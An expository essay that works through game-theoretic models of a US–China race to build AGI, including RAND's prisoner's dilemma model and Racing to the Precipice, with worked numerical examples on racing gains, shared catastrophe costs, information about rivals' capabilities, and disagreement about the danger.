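# Static models of the AI race: what they leave out, and what uncertainty, disagreement and learning would change

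## What does a static race model assume, and what does it conclude?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Companies in the United States and elsewhere are openly trying to build it, and governments increasingly treat progress towards it as a matter of national power. Many people describe this as a race, in which each side hurries because it expects whoever arrives first to gain a great deal, and hurrying leaves less time to make the technology safe. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a way to check whether that description is consistent and what would follow from it.

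A model of an AI race is static if each player chooses once, at the same time as the others, and nobody learns anything afterwards that could change their choice. Static models are easy to state and to argue about, but they leave out much of what governments worry about, such as who is ahead, how dangerous the technology is, what the rival intends and when the technology will arrive. Whether the conclusions still hold once those uncertainties are added depends on exactly what the static model assumes.

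### The RAND model

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the US public policy research organisation RAND, is a clear example of a static race model. It reduces the race to two countries and four numbers.

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players here are two countries. Each can choose Baseline, the ordinary pace of development, or Accelerated, a faster pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. A strategy is a player's plan of action, which in a game played only once means choosing one of the two. The model leaves out firms because it assumes that governments steer them.

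The model assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. That country, the first mover, receives a payoff of A. The other receives B, the value of adopting a technology that another country built. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the country that stays on Baseline comes first with probability x, which is less than one half, and the accelerating country with probability 1 − x.

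The fourth number, c, is a loss that both countries bear if either of them accelerates. It represents harms that would cross borders, such as the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, an AI system that escapes human control, or instability between great powers that ends in war. The loss is the same size whether one country accelerates or both do, and regardless of which country wins.

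Before subtracting c, each country receives at least B, and the winner receives A − B more. A country's expected payoff is therefore B, plus its chance of coming first multiplied by A − B, minus c if either country has accelerated. Because the two countries are alike, one table shows the payoffs for both.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Chance of coming first | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
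| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5 | B + 0.5(A − B) |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 1 − x | B + (1 − x)(A − B) − c |
| Baseline | Accelerated | x | B + x(A − B) − c |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5 | B + 0.5(A − B) − c |

### From the table to the rule

Three concepts let us predict the players' actions from this table. An action is a best response if no other action would earn the player more, given what the rival is doing. A pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines it as an outcome in which nobody would have gained by changing their own move alone. A dominant strategy is a best response to everything the rival might do, so a player who has one doesn't need to guess what the rival will do.

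Take a country whose rival stays on Baseline. If it switches from Baseline to Accelerated, its chance of coming first rises from one half to 1 − x, and the difference between coming first and coming second is worth A − B. The expected benefit of the switch, the racing gain, is therefore

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

The switch also creates a danger that did not exist while both countries held back. The country's payoff changes by g − c.

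If the rival accelerates, switching to Accelerated raises the country's chance of coming first from x to one half, and the benefit is again g. The cost c drops out of the comparison because the rival's choice has already exposed both countries to it, and holding back would not remove it. The net change is therefore g, which is positive as long as coming first is worth more than coming second. A country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too, however large c is.

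So the whole model turns on whether g is larger than c. If g exceeds c, accelerating pays against either choice by the rival and is a dominant strategy. Both countries accelerate, and each ends up with c less than it would have had if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that RAND itself produced. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it there in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row; Albert Tucker later added the story of the two prisoners. If c exceeds g, holding back is the best response to a rival that holds back, and accelerating is the best response to a rival that accelerates. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both Nash equilibria, and the game is a coordination game. (Readers who check the RAND appendix will find the right inequalities there with some of the explanations attached to the wrong ones. The result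 stands.)

To see the difference, let A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. These values are purely illustrative, because Abraham and colleagues assign none. The racing gain is (0.5 − 0.3) × (100 − 20) = 16. The table lists one state's expected payoff in each situation, for shared costs of 10 and 25.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff before c | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
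| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 76 | 66 | 51 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 44 | 34 | 19 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 60 | 50 | 35 |

With a cost of c = 10, a state facing a restrained rival earns 66 by accelerating and 60 by holding back. If the rival accelerates, the state earns 50 by accelerating and 34 by holding back. Both therefore accelerate and receive 50 each, although they would have received 60 each if both had held back. With c = 25, a state no longer gains by breaking mutual restraint, since its payoff would fall from 60 to 51. But if its rival accelerates, it still does better by accelerating too, earning 35 instead of 19. This advantage of 16 is the same as with the smaller cost.

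A shared loss of 25 is enough to end the prisoner's dilemma, even though it is far less than the value of the prize, which is worth 80 more to the winner than to the loser. The loss, c, only has to exceed the part of the prize that accelerating can be expected to add. Since x cannot fall below zero, that part is never more than half of A − B, which is 40 in the example. The RAND report's prose is less precise than its mathematics here. It often discusses whether the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, which sounds like a comparison between the whole prize and the whole danger. Someone who reads it that way will think that restraint requires a far greater fear of catastrophe than it does in the model.

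### What a coordination game does and does not promise

A coordination game offers better prospects for restraint than a prisoner's dilemma, but how much better depends on what each state expects its rival to do. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, accelerating changes its expected payoff by g − qc, so holding back is better only if q is greater than g/c. With g = 16 and c = 25, the threshold is 64 per cent. A government that sees a 50 per cent chance of its rival holding back should therefore accelerate, even though both sides would prefer mutual restraint and each would keep to it if it were sure of the other. At those odds, holding back is better only if c is greater than 32. Abraham and colleagues conclude from this that aligned incentives will not be enough unless the United States and China also have ways to share information and verify what the other is doing.

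The title of the RAND report names only one of its two cases, and other writers reject that label. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) a trust dilemma, which is another name for the coordination case. They argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing undermine it. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states care above all about survival, they say, then a race raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control over the AI and of damage to liberal democracy. In RAND's terms, they claim that c is larger than g. The RAND model contains no estimate of either quantity, so it is consistent with their claim.

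A 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches the same division from a different set-up. If neither side builds superintelligence, both receive zero. If one or both build it, there is some probability that the winner loses control and everybody suffers doom; otherwise the winner gains exactly what the loser loses. At a low probability of doom, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above a certain probability, it becomes a stag hunt, a coordination game in which one of the two equilibria is better for everyone. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at a probability of 10 per cent. The post responds to another commentator's claim that restraint could hold only if the probability of doom were "well north of 50%". On this model, that would be true only for someone who regarded doom as no worse than victory is good.

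The crossover point depends on how bad it would be to lose the race in the RAND model, through B, but not in the forum post, because the two define mutual restraint differently. In the forum post, it means that nobody builds the technology, so nobody loses. In the RAND model, it means a slower and safer contest that somebody still wins. A state that holds back still has a 50 per cent chance of coming second, and the worse second place is, the more tempting it becomes to improve those odds. Anyone who uses a race model to argue about the prospects of a treaty therefore has to settle whether the treaty would slow development down or stop it.

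### Chance, private information, disagreement and learning

A model like RAND's leaves out three of the four kinds of uncertainty, so an objection that it assumes away uncertainty should specify which ones.

Nobody in the model knows who will come first, but each country knows the odds and knows that the other knows them. Game theorists call this complete information, which means that the countries know the structure of the game, however much the outcome depends on luck. A is an expected value, already adjusted for uncertainty, so a payoff of 100 might be a sure 100 or an even chance of 200. Similarly, a c of 10 might be a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 in a disaster. A country that maximises its expected payoff treats a sure amount and a gamble with the same expected value as equivalent.

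Complete information also differs from knowing what the rival has done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes uncertainty about the structure of a game (who is playing, with what options and what payoffs) from uncertainty about the moves players have made. Game theorists call a game simultaneous when players have the second kind of uncertainty about each other, even if they move at different times. Two governments that decide six months apart are in a simultaneous game if neither can observe the other's decision. The countries in the RAND model are in a simultaneous game too, since each picks a pace without knowing the other's choice.

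Private information is what one player knows and another can only estimate. A government might know that its best laboratory is a year behind, or might hold test results, which its rival cannot see, suggesting that c is 25. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1967–68 how to analyse games with private information. Each player has a type, meaning its private characteristics, and the others choose using probabilities for the types it might have. The RAND model has no types, and its two countries have identical payoffs and information.

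Two governments with no secrets from each other can read the same safety research and still disagree, with one putting the shared cost at 10 and the other at 25. Standard game theory mostly excludes this through the common prior assumption, which holds that players start from the same probabilities and differ only because they have seen different evidence. Under that assumption, a rival's calm about the danger is evidence, since the rival may have seen something reassuring. Without the assumption, the rival may be calm only because it started from different probabilities. Economists have long argued about how reasonable the assumption is. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists were willing to let each person have their own preferences but not their own probabilities, given that the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each individual.

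Finally, a game with a single move leaves no time for learning. Suppose both governments think c is equally likely to be 10 or 25, and both expect tests next year to show which is right. A static model can represent their present view only by the average, 17.5, which is slightly above 16, so it classifies the situation as a coordination game. It cannot represent the options of waiting for the tests, or of starting fast and slowing down after a bad result. Learning also need not end disagreement. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) study two people with different priors who watch the same endless series of signals. Earlier work had shown that such people would eventually agree if both were certain how to interpret the signals. Acemoglu and colleagues remove that condition.

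These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Publishing test results can remove a difference in private information, but it may do little for two governments that have already read the same results and judge them differently. Delay is useful mainly if more evidence is on its way, and neither delay nor transparency removes the role of chance.

A model can have a parameter named "uncertainty" and still include only chance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, analyses two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause. Its "technological uncertainty" parameter is meant to capture doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. In the formula, however, the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always succeeds. The parameter sets how strongly a lead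 in capability affects who wins, and both states know its value. The paper finds that more of this uncertainty widens the range of conditions under which the states could pause, but this result concerns luck in the race. It does not show what states would do if they held different beliefs, and Roussel and colleagues leave beliefs about the danger to future work.

### The restrictions that the RAND authors name

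Abraham and colleagues list eleven assumptions of their model that later work could change. Two of them correspond to the distinction between secrets and disagreement. In discussing incomplete information, they note that real countries may have private information or be unsure about others' actions and incentives. They list differing perceptions separately, because countries may judge the benefits and dangers of AGI differently "based on the same information".

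A third restriction is that both countries move at once. The paper points out that governments may instead decide in sequence. Suppose State 1 chooses first, openly and irrevocably, and State 2 chooses after seeing the result. With c = 25, State 2 copies whatever it sees. State 1 therefore gets 60 by holding back and 35 by accelerating, so mutual restraint becomes the only sensible outcome. With c = 10, State 2 accelerates in either case, State 1 foresees this, and both race as before. Moving in sequence thus solves the coordination problem (c = 25) but not the prisoner's dilemma (c = 10). The solution requires State 1's choice to be open and irrevocable, and a promise to develop slowly does not by itself meet either condition.

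The model also assumes that AGI is certain to arrive. The authors suggest allowing for a world in which AGI never emerges, and for odds of arrival that change as research accumulates. They also present a version in which the countries invest in each round until AGI appears, instead of choosing only once. The model has only two players, whereas the actual contest includes private firms and other states. Roussel and colleagues add that a state is not a single decision-maker. A governing party facing an election in four years, for example, may value the near term more than the country's long-run interest would justify.

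The remaining items on the RAND list concern the payoffs. Some would change only the numbers. For instance, if a hasty programme causes small accidents and the public turns against it, the accelerating country gains less of a lead, x rises and g shrinks. Others could overturn the result. If it is better to come second, because the follower can copy the technology without paying to develop it, then B exceeds A, g becomes negative and Baseline is the dominant strategy at any positive c. Countries may also differ in what they would gain from winning or how well they could protect themselves from an accident. The size of the prize may be tied to the size of the danger, as it would be if the most valuable systems were also the hardest to control. The authors also note that they treat the invention of AGI and its spread through the economy as one thing, though the United States may be focusing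 more on the first and China more on the second.

### When a missing feature matters

Every model omits nearly everything, and this one is useful despite its eleven omissions because it identifies the quantities on which the answer depends and the direction in which each one pushes. When c = 10, the example is a prisoner's dilemma with a racing gain, g, of 16. An agreement to share the benefits of AGI might raise B from 20 to 60, which would halve the gap between winning and losing, reduce g to 8 and make mutual restraint stable. A measure that made acceleration less effective, raising x from 0.3 to 0.4, would have exactly the same effect. Better evidence of danger would also make mutual restraint stable if it convinced both governments that c is 17 and not 10. The model thus turns an argument about whether states "can" cooperate into one about particular magnitudes, which people can at least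 try to estimate.

Robert Solow opens *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* by remarking that all theory depends on assumptions which are "not quite true". The skill, he says, lies in simplifying so that the results are not very sensitive to the simplification. He calls an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions do depend sensitively on it, and says crucial assumptions have to be reasonably realistic. Dani Rodrik, quoted in a Cato Institute book review, similarly calls an assumption critical if making it more realistic would substantively change the conclusion. His example is the minimum wage, where the critical assumption is how much power employers have over wages. A minimum wage reduces employment if employers have to take the market wage as given, but it can increase employment if they are powerful enough to set wages.

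The same test applies to the shared cost in the RAND model. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates gains no safety, because c falls on everyone even if the careful country wins. That assumption may be right for the danger of war, which the race itself could cause. It is harder to defend for the danger of an AI system escaping control, because the first system to arrive presumably matters most. Roussel and colleagues instead let the probability of catastrophe depend on how careful the winner was.

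Under that assumption, both states in the running example lose c only if the country that comes first had accelerated. A lone accelerator comes first 70 per cent of the time, so the expected loss is 0.7c. Breaking mutual restraint is worthwhile if 16 exceeds 0.7c, so c must be below about 22.9. Joining a rival that is already racing raises the expected loss from 0.7c to c, so it is worthwhile only if 16 exceeds 0.3c, or c is below about 53.3. At the example's two values of c, the game is unchanged: it is still a prisoner's dilemma at 10 and a coordination game at 25. But when c is 60, holding back is now the best choice whatever the rival does, which is never true in the RAND table, however high c is.

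Roussel and colleagues obtain the same three regions in their own model, where racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest where a small lead gives a large advantage, the formulas in their appendix give boundaries of roughly 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of a safe victory. If the harm from catastrophe is below the lower figure, both states race. Between the two figures, racing and pausing are both stable. Above the higher figure, each state pauses whatever the other does. Fixing c is therefore harmless for a moderate danger, but for something close to extinction it leaves out the possibility that a state would pause on its own.

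The danger c, which the model treats as a fixed cost, could instead grow as more countries race, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues list. Suppose it is 10 if one country accelerates and 30 if both do, perhaps because each cuts more corners with the other close behind. If its rival holds back, a state still gets 66 by accelerating and 60 by holding back. If its rival accelerates, it now gets 34 by holding back and only 30 by accelerating. Each state therefore wants to do the opposite of what the other does, which makes the game chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The RAND appendix dismisses chicken as generally unrealistic for AGI, which is correct if c is fixed, but a danger that grows as in this example is enough to produce it. This would change the policy advice, because in a coordination game a state does well to reassure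 its rival that it will hold back, whereas in chicken that reassurance gives the rival a reason to race.

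## What changes when states do not know who is ahead?

The two countries in the RAND model are equally matched, and both know it. A real government can count a rival's chips, read its published research and still misjudge its best unreleased system by a year. It may also be unsure how good its own programme is, because nobody knows in advance which line of research will work. In an influential early model of an AI race, better information intensified the race, even though it could keep a state from hurrying needlessly because it overestimates its rival.

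### Why knowledge raised the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford, 2013; journal version 2016) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is random, with every value between zero and an upper limit µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI works as intended with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 0.3.

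A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The limit on capability, µ, determines how much capability counts relative to recklessness. With µ = 2, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point, half the largest possible difference in capability.

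Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows any capability, including its own. Both are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, or half a percentage point, which adds 0.005 to its expected payoff. But it now runs a 1 per cent risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The gain only just offsets the loss, and any larger cut loses more than it gains, so both teams stay at full safety.

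When each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a team near the bottom of the range will rarely win, so it has little to lose by dropping precautions that matter only if it wins. A team near the top will probably win, so it has more reason to be careful. In equilibrium, each team's safety level is half its capability, and only a team at the top of the range chooses full safety. The more capable team always wins, and the risk of disaster averages 33 per cent.

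If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead, for example, chooses a safety level of 0.3. Its rival could match its score only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain if it won, so the rival doesn't try. If the leader were any safer, the rival could overtake it and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. The average risk is 42 per cent.

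The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams.

| Upper limit of capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Risk if nobody knows | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Doubling µ from 2 to 4 reduces the risk much more under private information than under public information. Under private information, a reckless winner is a weak team that met an even weaker one, and two weak teams rarely meet when the range is wide. Under public information, a dangerous race requires only that the two teams are close, which can happen anywhere in the range.

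In the last row, where enmity is moderate, part of the result reverses, and making capabilities public is safer than letting each team know only its own. The claim that information about rivals is dangerous was therefore always conditional, though readers often forget the condition. Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but it is also the least realistic of the three situations, since a government knows something about its own laboratories. Armstrong and colleagues defended it by arguing that AI organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI was to build or which approaches would succeed.

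### How luck changes the result

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. Research rarely works like that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the set-up, with two states in place of several teams, and add luck. If one state's score exceeds the other's by d, its chance of winning is

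1 / (1 + e^(−md)),

where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.2 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning at m = 5 and 88 per cent at m = 10. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which approach will succeed, and high when the remaining steps are clear and the race is mostly a matter of effort. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example of this change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the US government could forecast fairly accurately how long it would take to build one.

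They then solve the game for the same three conditions. If neither state knows either capability, both choose the same safety level, which balances the extra chance of winning against the extra risk. With the values from their main simulation, µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the formula gives a risk of about 1 per cent at m = 5, 11 per cent at m = 10 and 20 per cent when luck plays no part. If each state knows only its own capability, stronger states are again more careful. If both capabilities are public, safety depends on the gap between them, and the game generally has to be solved by computer.

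For maximal enmity, however, the public case is simple enough to work out by hand from their payoff function. The table compares two states that know they are equal with two that know they are one point apart. One point is the most a state could gain by abandoning all its precautions.

| Decisiveness (m) | Risk if the states are equal | Risk if they are one point apart |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% |
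| 5 | 60% | 17% |
| 10 | 80% | 18% |
| No luck | 100% | 0% |

Revealing capabilities is harmful when two states learn that they are close, because each then sees that a little less caution could decide the race. It helps when they learn that they are far apart, since the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. The harm from learning that they are close depends on how decisive a small edge is. At m = 2, even equal states take every precaution, because a small edge improves their chances too little to justify the danger.

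When the gap is wide, most of the remaining danger comes from the laggard. At m = 10, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.90 and the laggard 0.11, and the laggard still wins one time in nine. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result for human participants, who were paired as rival companies and chose safe or unsafe development over at least five rounds. Both players saw the same information, so the experiment is evidence about rivals who know the gap, not rivals who have to guess it.

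A wide gap also doesn't always reduce risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper found that a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high.

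### Where the earlier result survives

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that one part of the 2013 result holds at every level of decisiveness: a race in which no state knows any state's capability, even its own, is at least as safe as one in which each state knows its own.

The other part, that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge, still holds only in highly decisive races between hostile states. In the main simulation, public knowledge is the most dangerous condition when decisiveness is above about 6. At lower levels, private information is the most dangerous, and states would be safer if they revealed their capabilities. This is because states that know they are close quickly become more careful as decisiveness falls and a small lead gives little advantage. A weak state that knows only its own capability has less reason to change, because it expects to be some distance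 behind.

Even with no luck at all, the range of capability has to be wide enough. At an enmity of 0.9, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put the crossover at µ = 1.44, the very value in the simulation, and there both conditions carry a risk of 49 per cent. (The general condition printed in the article would put it at about 2.84. That cannot be right, since at µ = 2 the same formulas already give a risk of 38 per cent under public information and 30 per cent under private information.)

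A government deciding whether to reveal its capabilities would first need to know how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues, in a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, recommend openness at least in the early and uncertain stages of a technology. They note that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results and still invested in safety, which the 2013 model would not predict. This is consistent with a race of low decisiveness, but also with laboratories that weren't very hostile to each other. In the 2023 draft of the article, Emery-Xu and colleagues treated talk of imminent human-level AI as hype, because experts still thought it was decades away. Anyone who believes the path has become clearer since then should place AI nearer the decisive end, where their model favours secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn against relying heavily on any one model, including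 their own.

They also relax the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. A state that is behind may run dangerous tests of its own, so they make overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. Weak states then become more careful if they are not complete enemies of their rival, because their precautions matter even when they lose. But every state also benefits less from its own caution, since part of that benefit goes to the rival, and this effect is stronger. When nobody knows any capability and m = 10, the risk rises from 11 to 51 per cent if the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's. In the RAND model, too, the danger comes from either country's haste, whoever wins.

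### A leader and a laggard in the running example

The same two forces appear in the running example, where coming first is worth 80 more than coming second. In the original version, a state that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent, which multiplies its odds by 7/3, from 1:1 to 7:3. Suppose acceleration also multiplies the odds by 7/3 for a state that is ahead or behind. The table shows what each state would gain by breaking mutual restraint, before subtracting the shared cost c.

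| Chances of coming first at equal pace | Leader's racing gain | Laggard's racing gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 16 | 16 |
| 80–20 | 8.3 | 13.5 |
| 95–5 | 2.2 | 4.8 |

At the lower shared cost, c = 10, evenly matched states still race. At 80–20, the leader would hold back if the laggard did, but the laggard would accelerate, and the leader then does better by accelerating too. At 95–5, restraint becomes stable even at this cost, because neither state gains enough by breaking it.

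Suppose both states know that one of them leads 80–20 but neither knows which. Each then expects to gain 10.9, the average of the leader's and the laggard's gains, so mutual restraint is stable if c is above 10.9. If they knew who was behind, c would have to be above 13.5, because the laggard would know that it had more to gain.

But ignorance can also do harm. Suppose that c = 10 and that the states are either evenly matched or 95–5 apart, but neither knows which, or who would be ahead. If the chance of an even match is 40 per cent, each state expects a racing gain of 8.5, which is below c, so restraint is stable. Disclosure would start a race 40 per cent of the time. If the chance is 60 per cent, the expected gain is 11 and both states race. Disclosure would then make restraint possible in the 40 per cent of cases where they are far apart. In this example, states are better off finding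 out how far apart they are only if they think the chance of an even match is above 52 per cent.

### When would unequal states agree to pause?

The race-or-pause model of Roussel and colleagues can also include a leader and a laggard. Its formula for the chance of winning is the same, but it replaces decisiveness with a "technological uncertainty" parameter, σ, equal to 1 divided by decisiveness. A pausing state has a safety level of 1 and a racing state 0.85, which gives the 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe, and C can be far greater than the value of a safe victory.

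The two boundaries given earlier for equal states, where W = 1 and σ = 0.1, follow from these payoffs. If both states pause, each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that breaks the pause raises its chance of winning to 82 per cent. It wins safely 69 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe 12 per cent of the time, so breaking the pause is worthwhile only if C is below about 1.59. If the rival is already racing, a state that pauses lowers its chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent, so pausing is worthwhile only if C is above 8.86.

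Restraint is easier when luck plays a larger part in the race. At σ = 0.2, a mutual pause is stable above 0.76, and pausing alone is worthwhile above 2.16. One of the two states always succeeds in this model, so the difference comes from luck in who wins, not from doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

The authors divide the possible outcomes into four "worlds":

- In Preemption, both states race.
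- In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in a coordination game.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Subversion, in which the laggard takes advantage of the leader's pause to race, can occur only when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states moved at the same pace, which at σ = 0.1 corresponds to a capability lead of 0.2. Both states then race if C is below 1.35. Between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, so the laggard races. Above 3.56, both pause without needing to trust each other. A known lead therefore makes a mutual pause harder to sustain if C is 2, because equal states could have managed one. If C is 5, a known lead makes a mutual pause easier, because equal states would still have to overcome their suspicion of each other.

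### Does doubt about the gap favour a pause?

In this model both states know the gap. Roussel and colleagues conjecture, following Armstrong and colleagues, that uncertainty about the gap would widen the conditions in which a pause is stable. A rough test using their payoffs supports this. If the lead is still 0.2 and σ is still 0.1, but neither state knows which of them is ahead, a mutual pause is stable when C is above 0.72, instead of 3.56. When C is above 2.03, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome.

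A mutual pause becomes less secure if each state knows its own strength, which is the more realistic case. Suppose each state is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong state is 0.2 ahead of a weak one, and each knows only its own strength. A weak state then keeps to a mutual pause if C is above 2.21. If strengths were public, two equal states could sustain a pause if C were above 1.59, but unequal states could do so only if C were above 3.56. So when C is 3, a pause holds if strengths are secret, but disclosing them would break it whenever the states were unequal. When C is 2, a weak state that doesn't know its rival's strength races, although two weak states that knew they were equal could have paused.

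The results of Emery-Xu and colleagues also make the conjecture doubtful. Because σ is 1 divided by decisiveness (m), the two values that Roussel and colleagues examine correspond to m = 10 and m = 5, on either side of the crossover at 6. Keeping capabilities private would be safer than revealing them at σ = 0.1, but revealing them would be safer at σ = 0.2, the setting more favourable to a pause. The comparison is imperfect, since Emery-Xu and colleagues study how careful the racers are and assume a disaster is never worse than losing to the bitterest enemy. It still shows that "more uncertainty about the gap" is too vague for a single prediction. The effect depends on whether states are ignorant of their own position or only of their rival's, and on how much the race depends on luck.

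All these models also assume that states cannot hide a change of course after the race has begun. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that start level and can change speed at any moment. The danger grows as the more capable firm moves further ahead of what safety research can handle. In one version, each firm sees the other's progress only after a fixed delay, when the other deploys a new system. Whatever the delay, the firms can sustain a safe common pace if the danger is high and cannot if it is low. At intermediate levels of danger, they can do so only if the delay is short enough, because a longer one lets a firm that breaks the arrangement build a bigger lead before the other responds.

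Two states that agree to slow down might be better off not knowing exactly who was ahead at the time, but still need to know that neither has sped up since. In practice, the same inspection may reveal both, which complicates the case for monitoring.

### Two misjudged rivals

The Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme to build an atomic bomb, provides some evidence of what governments do when they overestimate a rival. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The team showed that this was improbable, but Emery-Xu et al. report that Teller and his colleagues remained worried until after the first test. Emery-Xu et al. attribute the decision to put speed ahead of safety partly to uncertainty about how far Germany had got. In 1947 *Newsweek* quoted Albert Einstein as saying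 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

The case shows that fear of an unseen rival can hurry a dangerous programme, and that at least one prominent supporter would have acted differently with better information. It doesn't show that better information would have stopped the project. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. The case also doesn't separate the effect of fear from that of decisiveness, because American confidence that a bomb was achievable grew during the same years. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, that growing confidence alone would have made the race more dangerous.

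The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a clearer case of misjudgement. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had four, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the American build-up as the behaviour of a state that believed it was far behind and could not see its rival's capabilities. They think the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had been able to back up its claims.

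The dates support only part of this. The United States had more than 1,000 of the missiles by 1965, so it built over 95 per cent of them after it knew that it was ahead. The mistake may have started the build-up, and orders already placed may have carried it on for a while, but something other than ignorance of the rival must explain why it continued on that scale. The missile race was also a contest in numbers, with no single finishing line or prize for finishing first, so it is a weak guide to a race for one decisive technology. It does illustrate that a rival's public statements are not public information in the sense these models require, because Khrushchev's claims about his missiles left the world less well informed.

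## What changes when the two states disagree about the danger?

Two governments can know exactly how far apart their programmes are and still disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Suppose that in the running example one puts the shared cost c at 25 and the other puts it at 10. Each has told the other what it believes, and neither has changed its mind. (Having to guess a rival's beliefs is a different problem, covered later.) The racing gain, g, is still 16 for both. Here "optimist" and "pessimist" refer only to views of the danger, so the optimist is the state that puts c at 10 and the pessimist is the one that puts it at 25.

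### Why the pessimist follows

The optimist, with c at 10, is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it accelerates whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist, with c at 25, is in a coordination game and would hold back if the optimist did too. But it knows what the optimist believes, so it can work out that the optimist will accelerate. Its payoff is then 35 if it accelerates and 19 if it holds back, so it accelerates too.

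Both states think mutual restraint would have been better, the optimist by 10 and the pessimist by 25. Greater alarm would not change the pessimist's choice, because the size of c doesn't affect what a state should do when its rival is racing. In this model, persuading one government that AGI is extremely dangerous has no effect unless the other government's estimate of c also passes 16.

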